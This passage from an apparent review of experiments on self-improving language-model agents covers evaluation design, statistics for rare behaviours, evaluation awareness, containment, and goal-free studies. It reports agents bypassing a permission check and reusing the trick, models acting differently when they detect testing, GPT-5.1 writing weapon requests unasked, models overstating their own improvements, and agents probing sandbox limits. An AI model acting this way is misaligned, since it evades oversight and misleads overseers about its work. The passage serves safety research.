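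Qu and colleagues remove the benchmark for a different reason. They want to find out how much of the research an agent can organise when it must choose the problem and produce the evidence itself. People usually do that work, even for systems that can rewrite their own method of improvement. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hyperagents", single programs that can edit both the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes. The hyperagents' designers still fixed the tasks and the evaluation method.

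The drawback is that progress becomes harder to define and measure. If an agent decides to become more candid, a mathematics test will not detect the change. A fall in the mathematics score could mean that the agent got worse, or only that it was pursuing another goal. Experimenters who pick their test after seeing the results can also nearly always find an improvement. If a change has no real effect and the scores on four unrelated tests are each equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that at least one rises is 15 in 16. Experimenters should therefore name their tests in advance and report all the results.

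Experimenters could also ask the agent to state its aim before each round and have someone else build a test for that aim. This would work for recalling facts, but it is hard to see how anyone would test for "curiosity". Any fixed test is also useful only for a limited time. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, note that static benchmarks soon become outdated. An agent that already answers nearly everything correctly also has no room to show a gain.

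Scored experiments are therefore usually better for measuring the size and speed of gains, while experiments without a task are better for observing what an agent does when nobody has defined success.

### Six claims and what would count against them

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it | Design it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can improve without outside feedback | Hidden-test scores rise by more than an unchanged agent's scores vary | Scores stay flat or fall while the agent reports progress | Hidden tests named in advance, and repeated measurements of an unchanged agent |
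| Gains compound | A later version finds better changes than the original does from the same position | The original does just as well from that position | Both versions working as improvers with equal budgets, over many runs |
| Agents seek resources or wider permissions unprompted | The agent takes or requests access that its instructions and work don't call for | It leaves useful access alone over many runs | Resources within reach that the prompt doesn't mention |
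| Values stay stable | Behaviour in the same situations stays within a margin set beforehand | Behaviour moves outside the margin and stays there | Tests of actions as well as words, before and after the changes |
| Agents stop by themselves | The agent repeatedly stops well before the limit, once changes no longer help | It runs to the limit, or stops while easy gains remain | A high limit, and wording that doesn't suggest stopping |
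| Stronger models differ from weaker ones | Behaviour changes steadily with ability across several models | Equally able models differ just as much from one another | The same harness and wording for every model, and many runs of each |

A single experiment can rarely test all six, because they require conflicting designs. Measuring compounding requires long runs with large budgets, while measuring a rare behaviour requires many separate runs, which is usually practical only if each run is short.

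To test the claim about outside feedback, we first have to define "outside feedback". Yang and colleagues call a model self-improving if the process runs without continuous human supervision, even when a separate teacher model or automatic checker judges its work. By that definition, an agent could improve itself while something else supplied all the information about what was better. The claim in the table is narrower, because the agent may learn whether it is succeeding at its aim only from its own tests. Ordinary error messages, which Qu and colleagues return in every setting, are a reasonable exception, because an agent that learns its program has crashed still doesn't know whether the program was a good idea.

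Testing a claim about stable values requires evidence from more than one point in time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One does so once and saves nothing, while the other saves the method as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it again in later work. Only the second is a case of drift, although the original act was the same. Experimenters can distinguish drift from a repeated response to the same temptation by removing whatever prompted the act and checking whether the behaviour continues.

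A model's answers can also stay the same under one test condition even though training has changed the model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same trained model behaved steadily worse as the share rose. An experiment on self-modification that tested its agent only with reasoning on could miss such a change. The result comes from one small model that Kaplan deliberately trained on harmful advice, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it is common.

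Comparing stronger and weaker models is difficult because models from different companies also differ in training, hidden instructions and style. Comparing successive models from one company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Even if all three runs of one model stop and all three runs of another continue, the difference could be due to chance. When three of six runs stop and three continue, chance alone would divide them this cleanly between the models one time in ten.

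### Resources must be within reach

An experiment can test whether an agent seeks resources only if there are resources within its reach. In Stroganov's runs, models could only rewrite a system prompt, and had no access to money, accounts or a second machine. A model could write about wanting power but had almost no way to acquire it. Stroganov searched the prompts from the no-goal runs for such language. The absence of resource-seeking in this setup is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do on a computer with an open network connection.

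Richer environments have the opposite problem. Meng and colleagues put shared budget and permission controls on the services in their environment and allow $500 of services per benchmark run. Spending is easy to observe there, but the agent is trying to raise a score, which explains why it spends. Qu and colleagues use no score in two of their settings, but their instructions forbid the agent to look for protected test material or private service paths. An agent that looked anyway would be disobeying an instruction, which matters for safety but is different from seeking access that nobody had mentioned.

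Kaplan measures the tendency with questions. His self-interest battery contains 30 situations, each worded in six ways, and records whether the model seeks an extra resource or capability, declines it or hedges. The right answer is to decline anything the task doesn't need. That standard is hard to apply when there is no task, because nothing determines how much is enough. The answers also show only what a model says about an offer. An agent at work might behave differently, or seek extra resources or capabilities that nobody offered.

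To test this directly, experimenters could leave something useful but unnecessary in the agent's workspace, such as a working password for a larger computer, without mentioning it. They would then compare agents given no goal, agents told to improve themselves and agents told to sort some files. If only the agents told to improve themselves used the password, the instruction would be the likely reason. If the file-sorting agents used it just as often, the explanation would have to be more general, perhaps a habit of trying whatever they find. Repeating the test with a password that opens nothing useful would help distinguish that habit from an interest in computing power.

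### Other explanations for the same behaviour

When an agent has been told to improve itself, even hard work toward that goal is no evidence of a drive to improve. The instruction explains why the agent uses the computing power it was given, but not why it would take more without permission.

Removing the instruction to self-improve helps only if nothing else in the prompt suggests it. Stroganov's no-goal prompt lists things the model might want to do, including modifying its prompt in ways that seem interesting. A cleaner comparison would describe the tools without suggesting what to do with them. Another would add unrelated tools, such as a drawing program, to see whether the agent still chose to work on itself.

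The same caution applies to stopping, since Stroganov and Qu et al. both tell the agent that it may stop. An agent that declares a stop is therefore using an option it was offered. To test whether it would look for a way to stop on its own, experimenters would have to leave out the suggestion.

A model may also imitate stories about AI. Language models' training text includes decades of fiction and argument about machines that rewrite themselves and escape control. A prompt that gives a model the tools to change itself resembles the opening of such a story, and the model may continue it. Some of the prompts that Grok-4 wrote for itself in Stroganov's runs mention JARVIS, the computer assistant from the *Iron Man* films, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, though Stroganov treats these references as part of the Grok brand. Imitation can also produce reassuring results, since a model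 that writes "honesty" into its prompt may be repeating how companies have taught assistants to describe themselves.

Experimenters can check for imitation by removing the dramatic cues. They could present the same files as an ordinary program's settings, without saying that the program is the agent, and see whether the agent still protects or extends them. If the behaviour disappears, the cues probably caused it. The behaviour could still do harm, because an agent acting out an escape story would be using real passwords. But forecasts of the danger would then have to account for how people describe the work to the agent.

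An agent can also make errors when it judges its own work. Anthropic has tested whether its models favour text they believe a Claude model wrote. According to *Section 4b*, a web summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. Simple favouritism may therefore be fading, but a self-improving agent can still misjudge its work in other ways, because it chose the change, wrote the test and usually knows which answer came from the new version.

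Hiding that information from the judge helps, and so does showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that always prefers the first answer will contradict itself when the order changes, but one that guesses at random will still agree with itself half the time, so the check needs many comparisons. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases largely cancel if the same judge rates the agent before and after a change, unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots. In a self-improvement loop, the judge may change too, which Gong and colleagues call evaluator drift, and its biases then may not cancel. They add that a fixed judge can also distort selection, for example by rewarding completed tasks while overlooking permission violations.

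Finally, frozen weights limit what an agent can gain, because improving its prompts or tools doesn't improve the model it uses to come up with the next change. An agent that stops improving after three rounds may have run out of ideas, or it may have reached the limit of what any harness could do with that model. Experimenters could estimate the limit by having skilled engineers build the best harness they can for the same model. An agent that rises from 50 points to 61 and then levels off has probably reached the limit if the engineers' harness scores 62, but has stopped far short of it if theirs scores 80.

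### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. It could behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. Either would make an experiment on its dispositions misleading.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each of the three companies' models, the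 newest scored highest. Companies have since released stronger models, including the GPT-6 Astra that Qu and colleagues used as an outside improver, so these figures may well be too low for current models.

Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think of it unasked. How often models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower limit, which varies widely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare, but considered it likely that models are sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. Li and colleagues cite a much higher figure from Anthropic, whose Claude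 Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning tests in 20% of cases to 80% during training.

Readings of a model's internal activity give an estimate between these limits. In Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, about 29% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model suspected a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the web summary of the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Outside researchers usually can't take such readings of commercial models.

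The evidence is less clear on how much this recognition matters. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often models complied with harmful requests by altering the internal signals associated with awareness. Kaplan, however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In his own experiment, drift was no lower on the questions that looked most like tests, though he can't rule out an effect. The experiments that altered internal signals are the best evidence that awareness can change behaviour, but they don't show how often it does so when researchers don't intervene.

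Much of this debate about detection matters little for experiments on self-improvement, because the agent can learn from the prompt that it is being studied. Two of Stroganov's three wordings use the word "experiment", and Qu and colleagues tell the agent that there is a formal evaluation it can't see. Good behaviour in such a run shows how a model acts when it has been told that it is being studied. An experiment would need a second version, presented as routine maintenance, to find out whether that knowledge made a difference.

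### What a run of uneventful results can show

Many of the behaviours that worry people may be rare, so an experiment will often find none. How tightly that result limits the true rate depends on the number of independent runs. If an agent shows a behaviour in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%.

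| Independent runs, none with the behaviour | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Stroganov ran each model nine times, three times under each wording, for 54 runs in all. A behaviour that never appeared in one model's nine runs could still occur in more than a quarter of that model's runs. Three runs of one model under one wording rule out very little, even if the behaviour appears in none of them. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 58% chance of the behaviour not appearing in any of the 54 runs.

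The 5.4% bound also applies only to the average over the six models. Suppose one model had a 25% chance of doing something dangerous in each run and the others never did. The average rate would be about 4.2%, which is within the bound, and there would be a 7.5% chance that none of that model's nine runs showed the behaviour.

Counting rounds instead of runs doesn't solve the problem. Fifty-four runs of 20 rounds are not 1,080 independent trials, because each round inherits its prompt and notes from the round before. An agent that settles into a harmless pattern in round two will probably repeat it, so the later rounds add little information.

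The calculation also assumes that the experimenters would notice the behaviour every time it occurred. If their method catches only half of the cases, the bound for 54 runs doubles to about 11%. The bound also holds only under the conditions of the experiment. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being studied could show the behaviour more often elsewhere.

A positive result is better evidence about whether something can happen, but it doesn't make the estimate of how often it happens any more precise. One event in 54 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 9.9%.

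Results that show no change need similar treatment. In Kaplan's example, the rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers each before and after, that is 4 bad answers against 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. He recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. A finding of no drift is much more informative if readers know that the test would have detected a shift of three percentage points.

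### The hazard of the experiments themselves

These experiments create, on a small scale, the conditions that the arguments warn about. The risk is low when a model can rewrite only its system prompt, because the result is a page of text that people can read and delete. The risk rises when the agent can run programs, train models or use a network, and when changes carry over from one round to the next.

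Even a prompt-only experiment can have unplanned effects. In Stroganov's runs, GPT-5.1 tested whether its new prompt would refuse dangerous requests by writing some, including requests for instructions on making weapons. The new version refused them properly, but they triggered a content-policy warning from OpenAI. No harm followed, and the test had a sensible purpose, but nobody had asked the model to write such requests. Experimenters who let a model choose its own methods can't review every step in advance.

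The usual precaution is to isolate the agent on a machine with no route to outside systems, no real passwords and a fixed budget. The means of stopping it, the records of its actions and its earlier versions stay where it can't alter them, as in the setup of Qu and colleagues. Gong and colleagues also call for independent checks before a change takes effect, and for records that link each version to the changes that produced it. These records are necessary for recovery. If an agent has saved an unsafe trick and trained a new model on examples written with it, deleting the trick will not remove what the new model has learned.

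Isolation makes some claims harder to test. An experiment can't show whether an agent would acquire resources if there are none to acquire, but giving the agent real accounts would create the risk under study. Decoys are a reasonable compromise, such as a password that appears to work but only alerts the experimenters, or a simulated company with simulated money. However, a capable model may notice that its surroundings are artificial, and more careful isolation may make the experiment look more like a test. For an agent that can train its own successors, safety should still take priority over realism, since a misleading result is easier to correct than an escape.

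The hazard also depends on what the experiment finds. If gains compound, the agent at the end of the run will be more capable than the one the experimenters designed the precautions for. They can prepare by deciding beforehand what level of ability or kind of behaviour will end the run, and by giving the decision to stop to someone who isn't hoping for a striking result.

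## Experiments with no goal, or with "better" left undefined

Stroganov gave six language models only their own system prompts to work on. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI, and Gemini-3 Pro from Google. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the rest from 2025. Each model had three runs with no goal, three in which it was told to make itself happier, and three in which it was told to make itself better. Over the 54 runs, the models held 3,727 test conversations with copies of themselves. Other researchers have also left agents without a task, but with files, a notebook or a simulated body instead of a prompt to rewrite. Their results help show how much of the behaviour depends on the tools.

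### From an empty prompt to a declared stop

A model started with an empty prompt and tested each draft of the prompt by playing the user in conversations with a copy of itself. It then committed the draft, abandoned it or declared a stop. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet asked the copy for a ten-page essay on the history of paperclips, and the copy wrote about 2,800 words. Sonnet then said the request was only a test of how the copy handled an unreasonable request, and the copy conceded that it should have checked first.

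Claude Opus produced some of the shortest complete runs. Two of its three runs without a goal ended after a single commit. In one of them, it wrote a 147-word prompt with instructions to be honest about uncertainty, respect people's autonomy and stay curious. Opus justified one early stop by reporting that 19 test scenarios had revealed no clear failures and no change that would help.

The models committed at least one new prompt in each of the 54 runs, including the 18 without a goal. Since the tools did little else, the models may have been responding to the tools they were given rather than showing an inclination to self-modify.

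### When the models stopped

| Model | Stopped, no goal | Stopped, "happier" | Stopped, "better" | New prompts per run | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 17.7 | 44% |
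| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.0 | 4% |

Both Claude models declared a stop in every run, usually within three rounds and never after more than ten. GPT-4o did so in one run of nine, or 11%. To find out whether 20 rounds was simply too few, Stroganov let one GPT-4o run with the instruction to become better continue to round 101. It committed a new prompt every time and never declared a stop. (The average in the table counts this run as 20 rounds.)

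With only three runs per cell, one different outcome would change a cell's rate by 33 percentage points. Even so, the broad difference between models is hard to attribute to luck. Seven of the 18 runs with the instruction to become better ended in a declared stop, including all six Claude runs. If stopping were unrelated to the model, the chance that all six Claude runs would be among those seven would be about 1 in 2,650. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known.

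Stroganov concludes that the model matters more than the instruction. This is true of the Claude models, which always stopped, and of GPT-4o, which almost never did. But the instruction mattered a great deal for the other three models, which together stopped in eight of nine runs without a goal and in only one of nine when trying to become better. An instruction to improve may keep these models going. However, the wording without a goal also gave the broadest permission to stop, which could explain part of the difference. Grok-4's three attempts to become better also ended early, after 18 or 19 rounds, because they reached a limit on how much text xAI's service would accept.

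The Claude models were the more demanding testers. They held 14 to 18 conversations per round, compared with fewer than three for each OpenAI model, and rejected about 70% of their drafts. Their rejection rate is higher partly because any draft written in the round when a model stops counts as rejected, and 9 of Claude Opus's 34 rounds were final rounds of this kind. Careful testing was only weakly connected to stopping. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts but seldom stopped. Grok-4 never stopped when trying to become better, although it reused old test questions in later rounds far more often than any other model, which is a sensible way to check that earlier gains have survived.

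### What the models treated as improvement

The models' attempts at a better prompt were quite different. The Claude models wrote short statements of values. GPT-5.1 wrote long, structured specifications, which grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400. Grok-4 kept adding good causes to a list, and in one run its prompt grew from a single 78-word sentence to 212 words. Gemini-3 Pro kept giving itself new identities, such as "Strategic Thought Partner" in round 5 and "Agile Strategist" in round 15.

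GPT-4o kept its outline and changed the adjectives. In round 50 of the long run, it replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering". In its note on the change, it claimed a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation.

Stroganov measured how much the prompt changed each round by dividing the number of distinct words that two successive prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. Two prompts with 80 words in common out of 100 would score 0.8. GPT-4o typically scored around 0.5. Gemini-3 Pro mostly scored between 0.19 and 0.35 when trying to become happier or better, because a new identity replaced nearly everything in the prompt. Grok-4 passed 0.9 within five rounds of trying to become better. One of its later commits did little more than add "health literacy" to a list, a change Grok-4 called "a genuine step forward".

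Grok-4 kept committing new versions after its prompt had almost stopped changing, so a text can settle even if the model never stops revising it. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes similar settling in a newer model, GPT-5.5, which repeatedly revised abstracts from a machine-learning conference. Its edits shrank quickly, and each text soon approached a version that the model barely altered. The paper suggests that writing tools could stop once the edits become small. In Stroganov's runs, that rule would have ended Grok-4's attempts early and left GPT-4o's running indefinitely.

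When told to become happier, the models wrote prompts that focused more on themselves. They mentioned the user in only 31% of these prompts, compared with 99% when told to become better. GPT-5.1 kept giving itself permissions, such as permission to like how it works, until one prompt reached 2,813 words. Gemini-3 Pro cycled through characters over 20 rounds, including the Weaver and the Gardener, and each new character criticized the previous one. By round 10 of one run, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI.

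One of Claude Sonnet's prompts eventually got shorter instead. It had 269 words after the first round and 371 after the second, then 188, 73, 50 and finally 8: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet tested the last version in more than 15 scenarios and found no loss of ability compared with the 50-word version. None of this is evidence that any model became happier, since the only measure was what the models wrote about themselves.

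### Whether the changes helped

Stroganov later checked a sample of the changes that models had made while trying to become better. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The check excluded Gemini-3 Pro because Google no longer offered it.

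| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Over all 76 comparisons, the new prompt won 18 times and the old one 16 times, although the model that made each change had judged it worth committing. GPT-5.1 did worst. It tended to prefer the shorter, more focused answers it gave under its older prompts, so by its own later judgement, the changes it had recorded as progress were making it worse.

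GPT-4o must have been choosing largely by the position of the answers, because guessing would have produced 20 reversals in a row only about one time in a million. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o's preference for one position may have been strong enough to hide a modest difference. Stroganov's second judge can't settle this, because it was the same model with no prompt. A different model, or a person, would be a better judge.

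Nine of the Claude models' eleven wins come from their first commits, where the old prompt was empty and the comparison was with the model's ordinary behaviour. Their later changes supplied only six comparisons, which split evenly between better, worse and no consistent preference. The Claude models may have stopped at a sensible point, but six comparisons are too few to establish that, and the audit cannot show what they would have found if they had continued.

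Even a first prompt did not reliably improve on an empty one. Across the five models, it did better in 9 of 16 comparisons and worse in 5.

Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes, including evaluations, declarations that they were stopping and reasons for commits, and found no case where a model considered whether an apparent gain might be noise. No model repeated a test to see whether the result would hold. A model that treats one conversation as decisive can easily mistake luck for progress, and this applies to Claude's decisions to stop as much as to GPT-4o's decisions to continue.

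### Which values persisted

Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as values in the final prompts of at least five of every model's nine runs, counting accuracy and transparency as forms of honesty for GPT-4o. Helpfulness met the same threshold for every model except GPT-4o, which expressed it as a value in only four runs. Other values were specific to certain models. The Claude models and GPT-5.1 often wrote about acknowledging uncertainty, while Grok-4 stressed playfulness.

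The three shared values were present from the first commit, so the models probably had them before the task began. Stroganov tested this by asking five of the models, with no system prompt, to describe their values. Each model's self-written prompts were closer to its own description than to the other models' descriptions, although the margin for Grok-4 was very small. The models seem mainly to have written down values that training had already produced. This fits Salvaggio's worry that an agent without an outside test may only amplify its existing tendencies.

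The vocabulary was less stable than the overall pattern. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the words it had used for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sonnet's eight-word prompt mentions neither help nor uncertainty. A model's training still shapes its behaviour when the prompt doesn't mention a value, so dropping a word doesn't mean that the model has lost the value, and keeping one is weak evidence that the behaviour has survived. Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts and did not test behaviour, such as whether a model refused the same dangerous requests after 20 rounds as it had before the first.

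Claude models did much of the study's labelling, including the classification of values, and Claude helped write the paper. Stroganov discloses the help with writing as a possible source of bias, since two of the six subjects were Claude models. The counts of stops and commits came directly from the run records and don't depend on a model's judgement.

### Whether anything resembled resource-seeking

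Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the 18 runs without a goal for words associated with seeking power. The first 14 terms, such as "overthrow" and "power-seek", had no matches. Stroganov then searched for 23 more, including "acquire resources", "resist shutdown" and the stem of "self-preservation". Only "exploit" and "persuade" appeared. "Exploit" was in lists of things to refuse, and "persuade" was in advice to persuade by logic.

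A search like this can miss a lot, because a prompt that asked for more memory or a longer context would not have matched any of the terms. The search also excluded the 556 prompts from the runs with an instruction, although a separate classification of the first and last prompts of every run found no value directed at power or deception. Because the models had almost nothing they could acquire, even a complete search could have found only stated ambitions.

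### Agents with a notebook and a person to talk to

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents neither a task nor a way to rewrite their system prompts. The agents could keep notes from one cycle to the next and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Their system prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider ran six models three times each, for 18 runs of ten cycles. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

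Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent invented a variant of a search method based on ant trails, in which "negative pheromones" mark routes to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run code, looked for bugs by working through the program in its head.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and was wrong.
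- In seven runs, the agent turned to philosophy, usually about its own nature. One Claude Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same once every plank is new, and applied it to its own identity.

All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 became projects, and all three Claude Opus runs became philosophy. Grok 4 produced one run of each kind, and the other two models were mixed. These results are weaker evidence of stable differences between models than they look, because Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs of one model alike. Grok 4's three different runs show that this setting didn't force uniformity, but Stroganov's runs are still better evidence on this point because they used the models' ordinary level of randomness.

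The agents also had some direction, even though they had no assigned task. The system prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and said they had to choose what to explore. The operator's replies then influenced what they explored. When the Claude Opus agent asked about the conditions for winning their game, the operator answered that the game couldn't be infinite because the operator was mortal. The agent ended its run reflecting on how finitude creates meaning.

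No agent in the 18 runs asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. The lack of requests is somewhat more informative than Stroganov's word search, because these agents had someone to ask. But by the calculation in the previous section, the true rate of such requests could still be as high as about 15%.

### An agent that sets its own tasks

A much smaller model did less when it could choose its own tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B that proposes a task, carries it out and saves a summary for its next run. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious, and a short reminder signalled when to think of a task.

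Left to choose its own tasks, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to recognise perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in language models' training text. The agent sometimes proposed the same task again because it had not recorded finishing it, or had recorded the result but not the task. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. Much of the repetition was therefore a failure of memory rather than a preference for those tasks.

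The agent could read its source code but didn't recognise it as its own. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the files but failed when the same kind of question was about itself. This would seriously hinder self-improvement, since an agent can hardly change itself deliberately if it doesn't know which program it is. But these are qualitative observations of one small model, without counts or comparisons, and larger models may well do better.

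### Doing nothing until the time runs out

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, report the counts that the smaller studies lack. They placed ten models, mostly small or older ones, in simulated workplaces, such as a hospital planning its staffing, with files that contained unfinished business. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want" or something similarly open. The agents had up to 50 turns and could stop at any time.

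In 80% of these runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it reached the limit. Agents spent much of their time rereading files. In about a third of the runs, they said they needed an instruction, although they had no way to ask for one. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped, much as the later Claude models did in Stroganov's study. An agent built on Mistral-Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and was still rereading the first file at the end.

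These runs suggest that some agents may reach the limit simply because nothing leads them to call the tool that ends the run. They need not be ambitious or want to continue. GPT-4o's 101 rounds may have a similar explanation. *OpenLife* (2026) also found that six long-running agents that could post to a chat server mostly replied to people or to one another, and seldom began anything themselves.

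Kozachek and Srivastava also counted the turns in which agents tested the limits of their surroundings. Agents rarely did this, and when they did, they usually reasoned about software that the system had blocked and seldom tried to escape. The same ten models averaged 0.87 such turns per run in an almost empty workspace and 0.34 when they had records to read. Experiments on pure self-improvement usually resemble the almost empty workspace, so they may produce more of this behaviour than an ordinary deployment would.

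Together, these studies suggest that agents mostly do what their tools make easy. Agents given only a prompt editor all edited their prompts, those given a notebook and someone to talk to developed projects and theories, and those given a folder of files read the files. None of the studies offered self-modification alongside an equally convenient alternative, so none shows that a model would choose to improve itself over doing something else.

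### What 2026 models have done

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Stroganov's or Szeider's experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest experiment is in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), which put agents in control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. Thirteen agents used Claude Opus 4.7, five used GPT-5.5 and five used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island returned to its original state, but the agents kept their notes.

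The prompts named no task, but the Opus agents climbed hills, built towers, tested the island's physics and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions and checked its notes before each one to avoid repeating a shape. Qwen3-4B had not used its memory this way. But the Opus agents had also received a file describing them as curious, easily bored and keen to explore, so the designers had supplied some of the motivation.

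Cloos and colleagues then gave the thirteen Opus agents four tasks they had not seen before, and compared them with new agents that had no notes. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, while the new ones averaged 3.5. They were no better at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than every new agent. Some notes contained mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and its towers grew taller once the researchers erased that belief.

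The agents had improved at some things with no task, no score and no change to their weights. Stroganov's models showed no such reliable gain, perhaps because the feedback differed. On the island, whether a tower stands doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, but a model that rewrites its prompt to be more thoughtful has only its own opinion of the result. The island experiment measured whether the notes helped the agents build and throw, not whether they helped them learn faster, so it didn't test for recursion.

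The agents had no option to stop, because a program told them to continue whenever they paused. Some sometimes replied with a single full stop and did nothing. One built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then sent one full stop after another. This is weak evidence that an agent may stop working even when it isn't offered the option, though these agents later started again.

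Stronger models also seem to do more when left alone. A judge model rated how playful the agents' activities were over their first ten hours, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5. The score adds up ratings for separate episodes, so an agent can raise it by doing more things or by doing more playful things. It is still unknown whether stronger models also stop sooner when they can rewrite themselves. Stroganov has released the code, so others could run the same loop on current models, though no longer on Gemini-3 Pro.

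## Experiments with a capability goal and no visible score

An agent told only to become "better" can count almost anything as success. Qu and colleagues instead asked an agent to become more capable, which other people can measure. They gave it thirty hours and the means to rewrite and retrain itself, then tested it on problems it had not seen. Several other studies from 2026 also hide the score from the agent, but they differ widely in how much they leave it to work out for itself.

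### One agent under seven goals

The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it started in the minimal harness described earlier. Each of the ten rounds ended with an accepted change to the agent's harness, its weights or both, and the changed agent began the next round.

Qu and colleagues ran the agent once under each of seven goals. One goal was to become more capable in general, three were to improve a specific capability, and three were to improve on a specific benchmark, where the agent could ask for its score. All the instructions also told the agent to keep the abilities it already had.

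The goals that named a capability were detailed. The knowledge goal was to answer unfamiliar questions accurately, keep qualifiers and units, separate evidence from assumptions and notice conflicts. The reasoning goal included a warning that longer answers were not the aim. The designers had mostly defined "better", and the agent had to work out how to achieve it and how to tell whether it had. Under the general goal, the agent also had to choose what to improve.

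Qu and colleagues measured the results with four tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical command-line tasks. The fourth test, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions, of which they used a fixed sample of 500.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
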